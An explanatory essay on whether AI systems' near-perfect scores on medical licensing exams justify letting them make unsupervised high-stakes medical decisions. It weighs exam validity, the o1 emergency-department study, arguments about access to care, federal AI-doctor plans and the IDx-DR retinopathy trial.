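# Does passing professional exams show that AI is ready to make high-stakes decisions unsupervised?

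## What licensing exams test and what an unsupervised decision requires

A person must pass a medical licensing exam before a state or country will let them practise medicine. In the United States, that exam is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now score near the top of the scale on USMLE-style questions. Some companies and states, including Utah, have begun to let AI systems make medical decisions that take effect without a person approving them first. These decisions are unsupervised, or autonomous, and they are high-stakes if an error could cause serious or irreversible harm. Whether exam results can justify such decisions depends first on what the exams measure.

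The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the USMLE, publishes practice questions in *Clinical Neurology Sample Items* (2025). One describes a 32-year-old woman who reaches the emergency department three hours after the sudden onset of a severe headache. It also lists nausea and vomiting, drowsiness, pain when her neck bends, an abnormal reflex in both feet, her vital signs and several normal findings. The candidate chooses which of five tests is most likely to confirm the diagnosis. The answer is a CT scan of the head, since the findings point to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that is often fatal.

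The other patient is a fictional 41-year-old woman described in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026). She tells a consumer triage tool, which assesses how urgently a patient needs care and where, that she has a headache that started the day before. She leaves out that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life and that it began as she lifted a suitcase. The model does not ask about these details. It suggests tension headache or migraine, mentions a haemorrhage only when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up. The case illustrates how a model can fail, but because it is invented, it cannot show how often this happens. Lack of medical knowledge would not explain the failure, because in a simulation study the paper cites, models of the same class reached the correct diagnosis with 97.5% accuracy when they received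 a complete history.

### How a licensing exam works

The USMLE has three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers basic medical sciences, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) covers patient care, and Step 3, which most doctors take after medical school, adds simulated cases. According to USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*, Step 1 has consisted since May 2026 of fourteen half-hour blocks of up to 20 questions each, all taken in one day.

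Most questions follow the format described in USMLE's *Step 1 Test Question Formats*: a short written case, one question and four or more options. Several options may be partly correct, but only one is best. The same guidance advises candidates to guess when unsure, because a blank counts as a wrong answer. Guessing is poor practice in a clinic, where a doctor who lacks the information to decide can ask another question, order a test or call a colleague. Multiple-choice questions give no credit for any of these unless the examiner has listed it as an option.

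Exam questions also give the candidate facts that someone else has selected. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult* (2026) includes a rubric of what makes questions easy or hard on PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants in the United States. In the easiest fifth, the case supplies every element the candidate needs, and nothing has to be inferred from the absence of a finding. Harder questions require more inference, but the person who wrote the case has still chosen which facts to include. The same is true of questions that unfold in stages. In one example from USMLE's *Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) Sample Test Questions* (2021), the candidate picks the next step for a woman with a swollen knee. Whatever the candidate chooses, the following screen reports that doctors drew fluid from the joint, which was the right answer, so a wrong choice loses a mark but doesn't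 affect the later course of the case.

Some questions in the same booklet require more than recall. They cover reading the results of a clinical trial, a research participant's right to withdraw, and what to do when a patient at risk of respiratory failure refuses hospital admission (assess whether she has the capacity to decide). A candidate who does well has shown broad knowledge and some judgement in applying it.

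The pass mark is a minimum. USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* puts it at about 60% of questions correct, varying somewhat between Steps and versions of the test, with no quota of passes or failures. MedSchoolCoach's *USMLE Step 2 Scores* describes how a committee set the latest standard for Step 2 CK, drawing on panels of outside physicians, surveys of groups such as residency directors and licensing representatives, and data on past results. The new pass mark of 218 is at roughly the 3rd percentile of first-time candidates from American and Canadian schools. Kaplan's *Passing the USMLE* lists pass rates for candidates from American schools of 91% on Step 1, 97% on Step 2 CK and 96% on Step 3. The exam therefore screens out a small group whose knowledge is too weak. Step 3, the last part, aims to assess the knowledge a doctor needs to practise without supervision, but a pass counts towards a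 licence only together with a medical degree and supervised training.

Two parts of the USMLE have resembled clinical practice more closely than the rest. Step 3 includes computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case over time. MedSchoolCoach's *USMLE Step 3 Scoring* explains that the score reflects how appropriately the candidate handles the case, with no single correct path. In Step 2 Clinical Skills, students saw actors playing patients in a mock doctor's office. The sponsors suspended that exam in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and later dropped plans to relaunch it (USMLE, 2021). No part of the current USMLE requires candidates to take a history from another person face to face.

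The system can tolerate that gap because the exam is one of several checks. Medical schools assess students at the bedside. Graduates then spend years in residency, treating patients under senior doctors who review their decisions. State medical boards require more than a passing USMLE result to grant a licence, and they can later restrict or revoke it. Patients harmed by negligence can sue. Passing Steps 1 and 2 therefore leads to supervised work, with further checks still to come.

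### The rise of AI scores

In the winter of 2022–23, ChatGPT scored close to the USMLE pass mark. By 2026, Sivanathan and colleagues described language models' scores on licensing exams as "near-perfect". Most such results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best known, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE, so it doesn't include the case simulations in Step 3. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) accepts such tests as an early signal of a model's performance but reports that researchers increasingly consider them insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

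### Knowing, performing and having permission

People who call an AI system "ready" tend to conflate knowing the answer, performing the task in real conditions, and having permission to act without review. Exam scores most directly measure knowledge.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of assumption that separate a benchmark score from performance in use. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that the user will supply all the relevant facts in one clear message. Researchers can test these by collecting real conversations, and can then build better benchmarks. Outcome assumptions concern what follows the conversation, for example that the patient will act on the advice. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark can settle these, however well designed, because testing them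 requires evidence of what people do afterwards. In the case of the woman with the suitcase, the task assumption is that the tool will learn her pain peaked within seconds, and the outcome assumption is that she will go to hospital when it tells her to.

Performing safely also means weighing errors by the harm they do. An exam candidate loses about the same number of marks for a wrong answer about a haemorrhage as for one about a sprained ankle. In a clinic, missing the haemorrhage is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan by orders of magnitude, as Sivanathan and colleagues stress. Let *p* be the probability of a haemorrhage, *M* the harm of missing it and *S* the harm of a needless scan. A scan is the better choice whenever *p* × *M* is greater than *S*. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless scan, the doctor should scan at any probability above one in a thousand, even when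 migraine is by far the most likely diagnosis. A system can therefore identify the most likely condition correctly and still make the wrong decision.

Permission is a legal and institutional matter. A final-year medical student may know the right drug and how to explain it to the patient, but she cannot sign the prescription. Whoever grants permission also has to decide who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes. Licensing boards and courts have long-standing ways to do this for doctors. A board cannot discipline a language model in the same way, so responsibility has to fall on a developer, a clinic or a clinician.

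### From information tool to independent decision-maker

AI systems can also be allowed different degrees of autonomy. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of medical language models and arranges them by what a system may do, on a four-level scale from L0 to L3. An unsupervised decision is beyond L3, so the table adds it as a final row.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
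|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explain medicine in general terms, with no personal advice | Explain what an MRI scan is |
| L1: transform and aggregate | Extract, organise and summarise records | List the drugs in a discharge note |
| L2: decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient; a clinician decides | Advise whether this patient needs an MRI |
| L3: supervised agent | Plan and prepare actions; a clinician signs them off | Draft the order for the scan and queue it for approval |
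| Beyond the scale: unsupervised | Carry out a decision that nobody has approved first | Order the scan, or send the patient home |

In their survey, Ye and colleagues treat exam questions as "low-cost unit tests" of factual breadth, useful for screening tools at L0 and L1. Higher levels require other evidence, and the unsolved problems of each level carry over to the next. At L2 they want to see whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and how often it breaks treatment guidelines. At L3 they want proof that it completes whole tasks correctly under supervision and leaves an auditable record. Under this scheme, a licensing score is evidence only for the lowest levels, far below unsupervised decisions. The survey also discusses future systems that carry out low-risk steps approved in advance, but it offers no test for a system that decides alone in serious cases.

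The second headache patient's case shows a weakness in the scale. Her triage tool only gives advice, as an L2 system does, but at L2 a clinician is supposed to read the advice and decide. She has no clinician, so if she follows the recommendation, it takes effect unreviewed. A system's autonomy therefore depends on who receives its output as well as on what its software can do.

Ye and colleagues also argue that a clinical system should act only when it can keep its risk of error below a set target, and should otherwise hand the case to a person. This is nearly the opposite of the exam's advice to guess. They would prefer a system that is 99% accurate on the 20% of cases it accepts to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of cases. Out of 1,000 patients, the first system would decide 200 cases and get 2 wrong, while the second would decide 800 and get 160 wrong. With the first system, however,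 clinicians would still have to see the remaining 800 patients.

### Terms of the dispute, and four positions

Much of the disagreement over exam results concerns two kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A question that lists every symptom may be a valid test of recognising a haemorrhage but not of taking a history. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance in the job. A licensing exam has it if the patients of high-scoring doctors go on to fare better, and there is some evidence of this for human doctors. A test can have predictive validity for people but not for machines, because a person who answers well has usually acquired other skills along the way.

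Studies of AI in clinics often report an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing professional reach the same decision. In one study of an autonomous primary-care system that Sivanathan and colleagues discuss, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only encounters in which the system's confidence passed a preset threshold. Among the excluded encounters, agreement was 87.0%. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was correct, since the AI and the clinician can make the same mistake.

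Agreement can mislead further when the dangerous condition is rare. McKinney and colleagues recommend a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would arise by chance. Kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose doctors find a haemorrhage in 5% of a group of patients, and a system answers "no haemorrhage" every time. It agrees with the doctors in 95% of cases but misses every haemorrhage. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is zero.

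People who accept these definitions still disagree about what high exam scores justify. Some think test results are already strong enough to let AI make certain medical decisions on its own, particularly where patients would otherwise face a long wait or have no doctor. Others would accept only evidence from trials that measure outcomes for real patients in actual use. A third group would give AI systems independence in stages, as with trainee clinicians, and review their decisions less as they build a good record. Others insist that a person must approve each high-stakes decision, however well the system performs.

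## The view that test results already justify letting AI decide

Those who would let AI make some medical decisions now, without a doctor's approval, can set out their case in five steps:

1. Society accepts exam results as evidence that a person is competent to practise medicine.
2. AI systems score higher than most people on the same kind of questions.
3. AI systems also match or beat doctors on harder tests, including the diagnosis of real emergency patients from their records.
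4. Many patients cannot see a doctor in time, or at all.
5. Withholding AI from those patients therefore costs lives.

Few people argue from exam results alone. Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, relies mainly on the fourth step. In *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he writes that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing", not between AI and a trusted family doctor. He would still require independent evidence of safety and effectiveness before any system is used. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, Martin Varsavsky founded Certuma out of frustration at waiting weeks for a dermatologist. The company aims to build the first independent AI physician approved by the Food and Drug Administration.

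Others stop short of the conclusion. In Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the head of a medical AI start-up relies on the third step and calls it close to "malpractice" for doctors not to seek second opinions from leading models, but a second opinion leaves the doctor in charge. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) favours as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify, so test scores are one consideration among several.

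### Equal treatment with human candidates

The first two steps form an argument from consistency. If a state lets a person with a passing score go on to treat patients, it needs a reason other than the score to refuse a machine that scores higher. The medical newsletter Peter Attia MD reports that newer leading models score above 90% on licensing questions, against an average of 59.3% for medical students. The real gap is probably smaller, since that average is close to the USMLE pass mark, which the great majority of American students reach.

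States have a reason to withhold a licence from an AI system that passes the exam, because a score is only one of their requirements. If the system were treated like a new graduate, it would begin supervised training. The same score may also be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person.

A defender can reply that supervised training exists to build and reveal skill with real patients, and that a system that has already shown this skill shouldn't have to wait years. This is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from real cases rather than on the exam. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) draw on the comparison with doctors to propose licensing AI systems, partly because general-purpose models fit poorly into device rules that the FDA has mostly applied to narrow tools. Even they write that independent practice "may still be a stretch".

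### o1 and attending physicians in a Boston emergency department

The best evidence for the third step comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It compared o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024, with two attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors who supervise trainees in American hospitals. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the method.

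The researchers drew a random sample of patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center over two weeks and whom the hospital then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. For each patient, the researchers took text from the health record at three stages:

- At triage, a nurse had recorded the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with a short note, an urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis.
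- After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the text covered the history, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
- At admission, it included the admitting team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

From this text, o1, the two physicians and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians, both members of the research team, read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced it, since the researchers had put all the lists in the same format. The blinding worked. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

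A list counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. The success rates were as follows.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 patients, while the two physicians succeeded for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages.

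This is much stronger evidence than an exam score. The patients were real, the notes were the hospital's own, and the physicians worked from the same information as the model. Adam Rodman, a senior member of the team, concluded that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Smithsonian Magazine. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better.

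The design nevertheless leaves out much of what an unsupervised system would have to do. Clinicians wrote every word that o1 read. Even at triage, a nurse had questioned the patient, chosen what to record and suggested a diagnosis. By the time of admission, the text contained the treating doctors' assessment. The study therefore tested how well o1 interprets a history that someone else took. It also could not include what a doctor sees and hears, such as how distressed a patient is.

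The task was to list diagnoses, and nobody acted on the lists. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. The sample contained only admitted patients, so the study cannot show whether o1 could safely send someone home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper does not analyze where the model fails. At triage, o1 failed to list the diagnosis, or a close one, for 25 of the 76 patients. If these were mainly older people or patients with unusual symptoms, the average would hide a serious danger to them.

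A separate experiment in the same paper bears more directly on catastrophic errors. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, virtual patients from a teaching programme and counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses it listed from the triage information. A doctor must consider these conditions, such as the haemorrhage in the earlier examples, even when they are unlikely. Across 18 cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, but in a quarter of cases it listed about 62% or less. It did not do significantly better than attending physicians, trainees or the older model GPT-4, although an experiment with so few cases could have missed a modest advantage. The study therefore does not provide the evidence that a defender of unsupervised decisions needs most, which is that the model avoids catastrophic errors.

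The paper's most striking result is that o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five written cases about managing patients, while doctors using conventional resources had 34%. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the marking scheme favours long answers because it mostly adds points for each correct item and subtracts nothing for needless tests. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study. Both are good reasons to discount the 55-point gap. The objection about long answers applies less to the emergency department results, where everyone was limited to five diagnoses.

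Other research weakens the third step. Peter Attia MD describes a 2026 study of 21 leading models on 29 written cases. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, but when the models had to list the plausible diagnoses early in a case, more than 80% of each model's answers were not fully correct. This is compatible with o1's success in Boston, where a list only had to include the right diagnosis. A complete list matters because a doctor needs to know which dangerous alternatives to rule out. But the 21-model study had no human comparison group, and the models worked without search tools or medical references.

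### When the alternative is no visit

An AI system that is less capable than a doctor might still help people who have no doctor. *The government wants AI doctors* comes from Empirical Health, a health-technology vendor with an interest in the subject, but takes its figures from outside research. About 71 million Americans live in areas with a shortage of primary care, and 46% of counties have no practising cardiologist. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a national shortfall of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. In 2024, 38% of Americans delayed or skipped care because of its cost, and 42% of those who put off care said their condition got worse.

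Suppose, as an invented example, that out of 1,000 patients with some condition, 50 come to serious harm if they get no care, 10 if they see a doctor and 30 if an AI system decides alone. Patients are three times as likely to be seriously harmed with the AI as with a doctor, but for 1,000 patients who would otherwise get no care, the AI still prevents 20 cases of serious harm.

The answer changes if the system also attracts people who could have seen a doctor. Let *n* be the rate of harm with no visit, *d* the rate with a doctor and *a* the rate with AI. Let *s* be the share of the AI's users who would otherwise have seen a doctor. Assuming that both groups are equally ill, AI reduces harm overall only if

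*a* < (1 − *s*) × *n* + *s* × *d*.

The right-hand side is the rate of harm the same people would have suffered without AI. With the invented figures, it falls quickly as *s* rises.

| Share who would otherwise have seen a doctor (*s*) | Harmed per 1,000 without AI | Effect of an AI that harms 30 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 20 fewer harmed |
| 20% | 42 | 12 fewer harmed |
| 50% | 30 | No change |
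| 80% | 18 | 12 more harmed |
| 100% | 10 | 20 more harmed |

The system's harm rate has to be lower than the rate in the middle column. That means under 50 per 1,000 if nobody gives up seeing a doctor to use it, and under 10 per 1,000 if everybody does.

Zikry's choice "between AI and nothing" corresponds to the top row. He gives no figure for *s*. For a service open to everyone, *s* is unlikely to be near zero, since most Americans did not delay or skip care because of cost in 2024. A state could keep *s* low by limiting the service to patients who have no doctor within reach.

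"Nothing" can also misdescribe what happens without AI. Zikry himself describes patients who go without treatment, get worse and end up in the emergency department. That is a bad outcome, but a system that wrongly reassures a patient could keep her from going there. The woman who strained to lift a suitcase might have gone to hospital if the triage tool had not assigned her to routine follow-up. In such a case *a* can be higher than *n*, and the AI is worse than no visit. The same can happen if the system prescribes a harmful drug for a minor illness that would have cleared up by itself.

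The access argument is most convincing for the simple requests that Zikry lists in the Los Angeles Times, such as birth control refills and treatment for cold sores, where delays cause patients real problems and most errors do limited harm. It could also hold for a serious disease that is badly undertreated. Zikry gives the example of heart failure, where only 1% of patients receive the recommended combination of drugs and more than half die within five years. The possible gain is large, but so is the harm from a wrong dose. An exam score provides no estimate of *n*, *d*, *a* or *s* in either case.

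### The bill in Congress and the federal plans

The political case is mainly about access. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. Existing law may prevent this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, argues in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that even a legal refill probably requires a human clinician.

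The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Schweikert introduced it. Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, a summary last updated in April 2026, lists no cosponsors and no later action. Even if the bill passed, a near-perfect exam result would not satisfy either of its conditions.

Federal officials have moved faster than Congress. Amy Gleason, an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., described plans for a way to regulate independent AI doctors in an interview that The Spokesman-Review carried. She compared the change to the decades it took self-driving cars to move from test tracks to city streets. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, cited a shortage of rural doctors when he said in March 2026 that his agency was in talks to bring AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of the year. Jewett reports in *US health officials move quickly to deploy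 medical AI despite concerns* that some officials consider the evidence of safety and effectiveness inadequate and worry about the influence of Silicon Valley investors.

The comparison with cars supports a slower route than the five steps. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state trials of AI prescribing, acknowledges that robotaxis became possible only after years of tests. No company put driverless cars on city streets because its software had passed a written driving test. Joe Lonsdale, who funds Meier's institute, is also a main funder of Certuma, which gives the institute a financial connection to the outcome.

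The largest practical attempt to build an independent AI clinician is ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme of the federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). ARPA-H has chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to develop agents that care for heart failure patients between visits and call in clinicians when needed. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agents should be able to adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise on their own. Stanford University will build a second AI system to monitor them for unsafe recommendations. The developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

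ARPA-H justifies the programme by pointing to the more than 200,000 Americans who die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease. If AI agents could prevent even 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 2,000 avoidable deaths, though delay would cause none if the agents turned out no better than present care. ARPA-H acknowledges that there is no clear way yet to ensure that such agents work safely and effectively at scale, and it has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess them independently. Kaiser Permanente, one of two health systems preparing to use the agents, plans to run them first in "shadow mode", in which they produce decisions without affecting care, and to test them in randomised trials.

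## The view that only trials in real use can justify it

Kaiser Permanente plans to run heart failure agents in shadow mode and then in randomised trials. Some researchers would ask for similar testing of any system that decides alone. They think a test score can justify trying a system, but that only evidence from real use can show it is safe.

Three papers supply most of the argument, though they support it to different degrees. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, find that exam scores are a poor guide to performance on real cases, but they want better benchmarks and do not insist on trials. Raman and colleagues argue that some questions can be answered only by studying what people do. Sivanathan and colleagues consider only the triage of patients whom no clinician has yet assessed, and conclude that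 evidence of safety does not exist for this use. Eight of the 13 people who wrote the last paper list an affiliation with Atman Labs, an AI company, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest. The affiliation matters because an AI company could gain or lose from a stricter standard, although readers can check the paper's central argument for themselves.

### Exam questions matched with real patients

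Alaa and colleagues borrow their method from psychology. Psychologists trust a depression questionnaire only if its scores track something outside the questionnaire, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. To run a similar check on MedQA, a benchmark of USMLE-style questions, the researchers took each question's correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten clinical notes that listed it in the assessment and plan. This let them compare a model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on patients whose care required the same knowledge.

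GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. On cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, it scored 29%, so a right answer on the exam barely helped predict a right answer about a patient. The other six models were each 3 to 14 percentage points more accurate on cases matched to questions they had answered correctly than on real cases overall. The model with the best exam score, 75%, got 36% of the real cases right, while Llama 3, which had the second-worst exam score, did best on them with 48%.

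These percentages come from GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are old models, so they do not describe today's leading systems. o1's results in Boston show that a later model can do much better with hospital notes. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common. The study is better evidence that nobody should assume a link between exam scores and clinical accuracy without measuring it. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish how well each benchmark predicts performance on their patients.

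### Equal marks for unequal errors

Even a benchmark that forecasts accuracy well could favour a dangerous system, because accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people with headaches use a triage tool and that 10 of them have a haemorrhage. Systems A and B each make 50 wrong decisions about whether to order a scan, so both are 95% accurate. A misses five haemorrhages and orders 45 needless scans, while B misses one and orders 49. With *M* and *S* again standing for the harm of a miss and of a needless scan, the expected harm is

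(number of misses × *M*) + (number of needless scans × *S*).

The table sets *S* at 1 and adds a more cautious system, C, and a rule that sends everyone for a scan.

| System | Haemorrhages missed | Needless scans | Accuracy | Harm if *M* = 1,000 | Harm if *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 45 | 95% | 5,045 | 545 |
| B | 1 | 49 | 95% | 1,049 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 150 | 85% | 150 | 150 |
| Scan everyone | 0 | 990 | 1% | 990 | 990 |

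An exam would rank A and B equally, although A does nearly five times as much harm as B when *M* is 1,000. It would rank C below both, although C does the least harm at that value and almost the same amount as B when *M* is 100.

As the last row shows, scanning everyone looks better than using A or B if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless scan, but it is the worst choice if a miss is a hundred times as bad. Sivanathan and colleagues want needless escalation to count against a system too, because it crowds emergency departments, leads to further tests and wears down the staff who respond to alarms. But they give no exact ratio of *M* to *S*, so anyone applying the argument has to choose one before ranking the systems.

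There is some evidence that models tend to make the more dangerous kind of error. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions on which 76.6% of errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. They also cite a simulation of 1,000 headache consultations in which cutting the patient history to 20% of the full information raised the rate at which models flagged that a decision could not yet be made only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

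Most benchmarks are not built to detect this. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical benchmarks and found that 25 left safety and fairness out of their design. Nineteen scored only one dimension, such as accuracy.

Unequal costs do not in themselves show that a trial is necessary, since the designers of a benchmark could simply penalise a missed haemorrhage more heavily. Sivanathan and colleagues describe what a suitable test would involve. It would use simulated patients who hold back varying amounts of information, and it would reward a system for asking, deferring or escalating when it knows too little. Its designers would also have to show that the simulation is realistic in three ways:

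- Clinicians cannot tell its transcripts from real ones.
- Rare, dangerous conditions appear as often and in as many forms as they do in reality.
- A system's score forecasts its results with real patients.

The third condition can be established only with results from real patients. Until a simulator meets the second and third conditions, Sivanathan and colleagues would use it only to screen out bad systems. Results from real patients are scarce. In a review they cite, only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomised trials using real-world data.

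### Questions that only outcomes can answer

A better benchmark can correct mistaken assumptions about the conversation (task assumptions) but not about what follows it (outcome assumptions). Raman and colleagues would test a task assumption by checking statistically whether the benchmark's prompts and responses follow the same distribution as those from real use. If patients write vaguer messages than the doctors who wrote the benchmark, the researchers can add vaguer messages to it.

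Some outcome assumptions concern whether patients follow advice. Another is that a convenient measure, such as health workers' approval of the AI's suggestions, tracks whether patients get better care. In the one trial that Raman and colleagues analysed, an Oxford study of chatbots with members of the public, each type of assumption accounted for about half of the gap between benchmark performance and performance in real use.

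They propose a staged evaluation that begins after a model has done well on a benchmark:

1. Compare the benchmark's assumptions with the intended use. Its designers should publish these in a standard document, which Raman and colleagues call a BenchmarkCard.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations from the place where the system will work.
3. Test the task assumptions, and improve the model wherever its performance drops sharply.
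4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance, and check whether earlier research has already tested them.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the important ones that remain.

If the fifth step showed that too few people followed a triage tool's advice to go to hospital, the developer could change the service around the model, for instance by sending reminders.

This is less strict than a rule that every system must pass a trial. Earlier research can stand in for a new study, and some assumptions can remain untested if they are unlikely to make much difference. The people deploying the system decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable, so a company in a hurry could accept too large a drop. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a single trial, that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards help, and that some outcomes take so long to appear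 that researchers will need a substitute measure.

### IDx-DR, a system with a trial behind it

One AI system, IDx-DR, has had federal authorisation to diagnose without a clinician since 2018. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), if the system finds more than mild disease, it recommends that the patient see an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another screening in 12 months.

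The FDA based its decision partly on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, more detailed images with a different camera, and three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's result. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the trial ended.

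The researchers had set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| Measure | Minimum that the trial had to rule out | Target discussed with the FDA | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

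With a separate target for each type of error, a system can't make up for missed disease with correct answers about healthy people. The trial ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75%, but the confidence interval extends below the 85% target, so the true sensitivity may fall short of it.

Among the 819 participants with complete results, the system missed 25 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Judging by the photographs, only one of those 25 had sight-threatening disease. It also flagged 65 of the 621 people who did not need a referral. Abràmoff and colleagues note that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

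The best support for requiring trials is the gap between the system's results in the laboratory and in primary care. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, so a regulator relying on that figure would have expected the system to miss 3 in every 100 patients with the disease. In primary care it missed about 13. Novice photographers and a less selected group of patients probably explain some of the difference. Some of it reflects a tougher standard, because the Wisconsin experts could see more of the retina than the AI could.

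The FDA permits IDx-DR only for the uses its evidence covers. The agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. It warns that the system does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease. In the trial, the system did not flag six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

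Errors in this decision are also easier to correct than errors in emergency triage. Everyone the system flags goes on to see a specialist, so only its negative results take effect without expert review. A patient it wrongly clears should have another chance of detection a year later, whereas the woman with the haemorrhage might die before she had another chance.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts liability for errors by contract in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system.

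Even this trial did not test everything Raman and colleagues would ask about. Clinic staff could not see the AI's results, so no one acted on them, and the researchers did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight. They relied on existing evidence that early detection of retinopathy is effective, the kind of substitute that the fourth step of staged evaluation allows. Patients may still not go to the specialist, since fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

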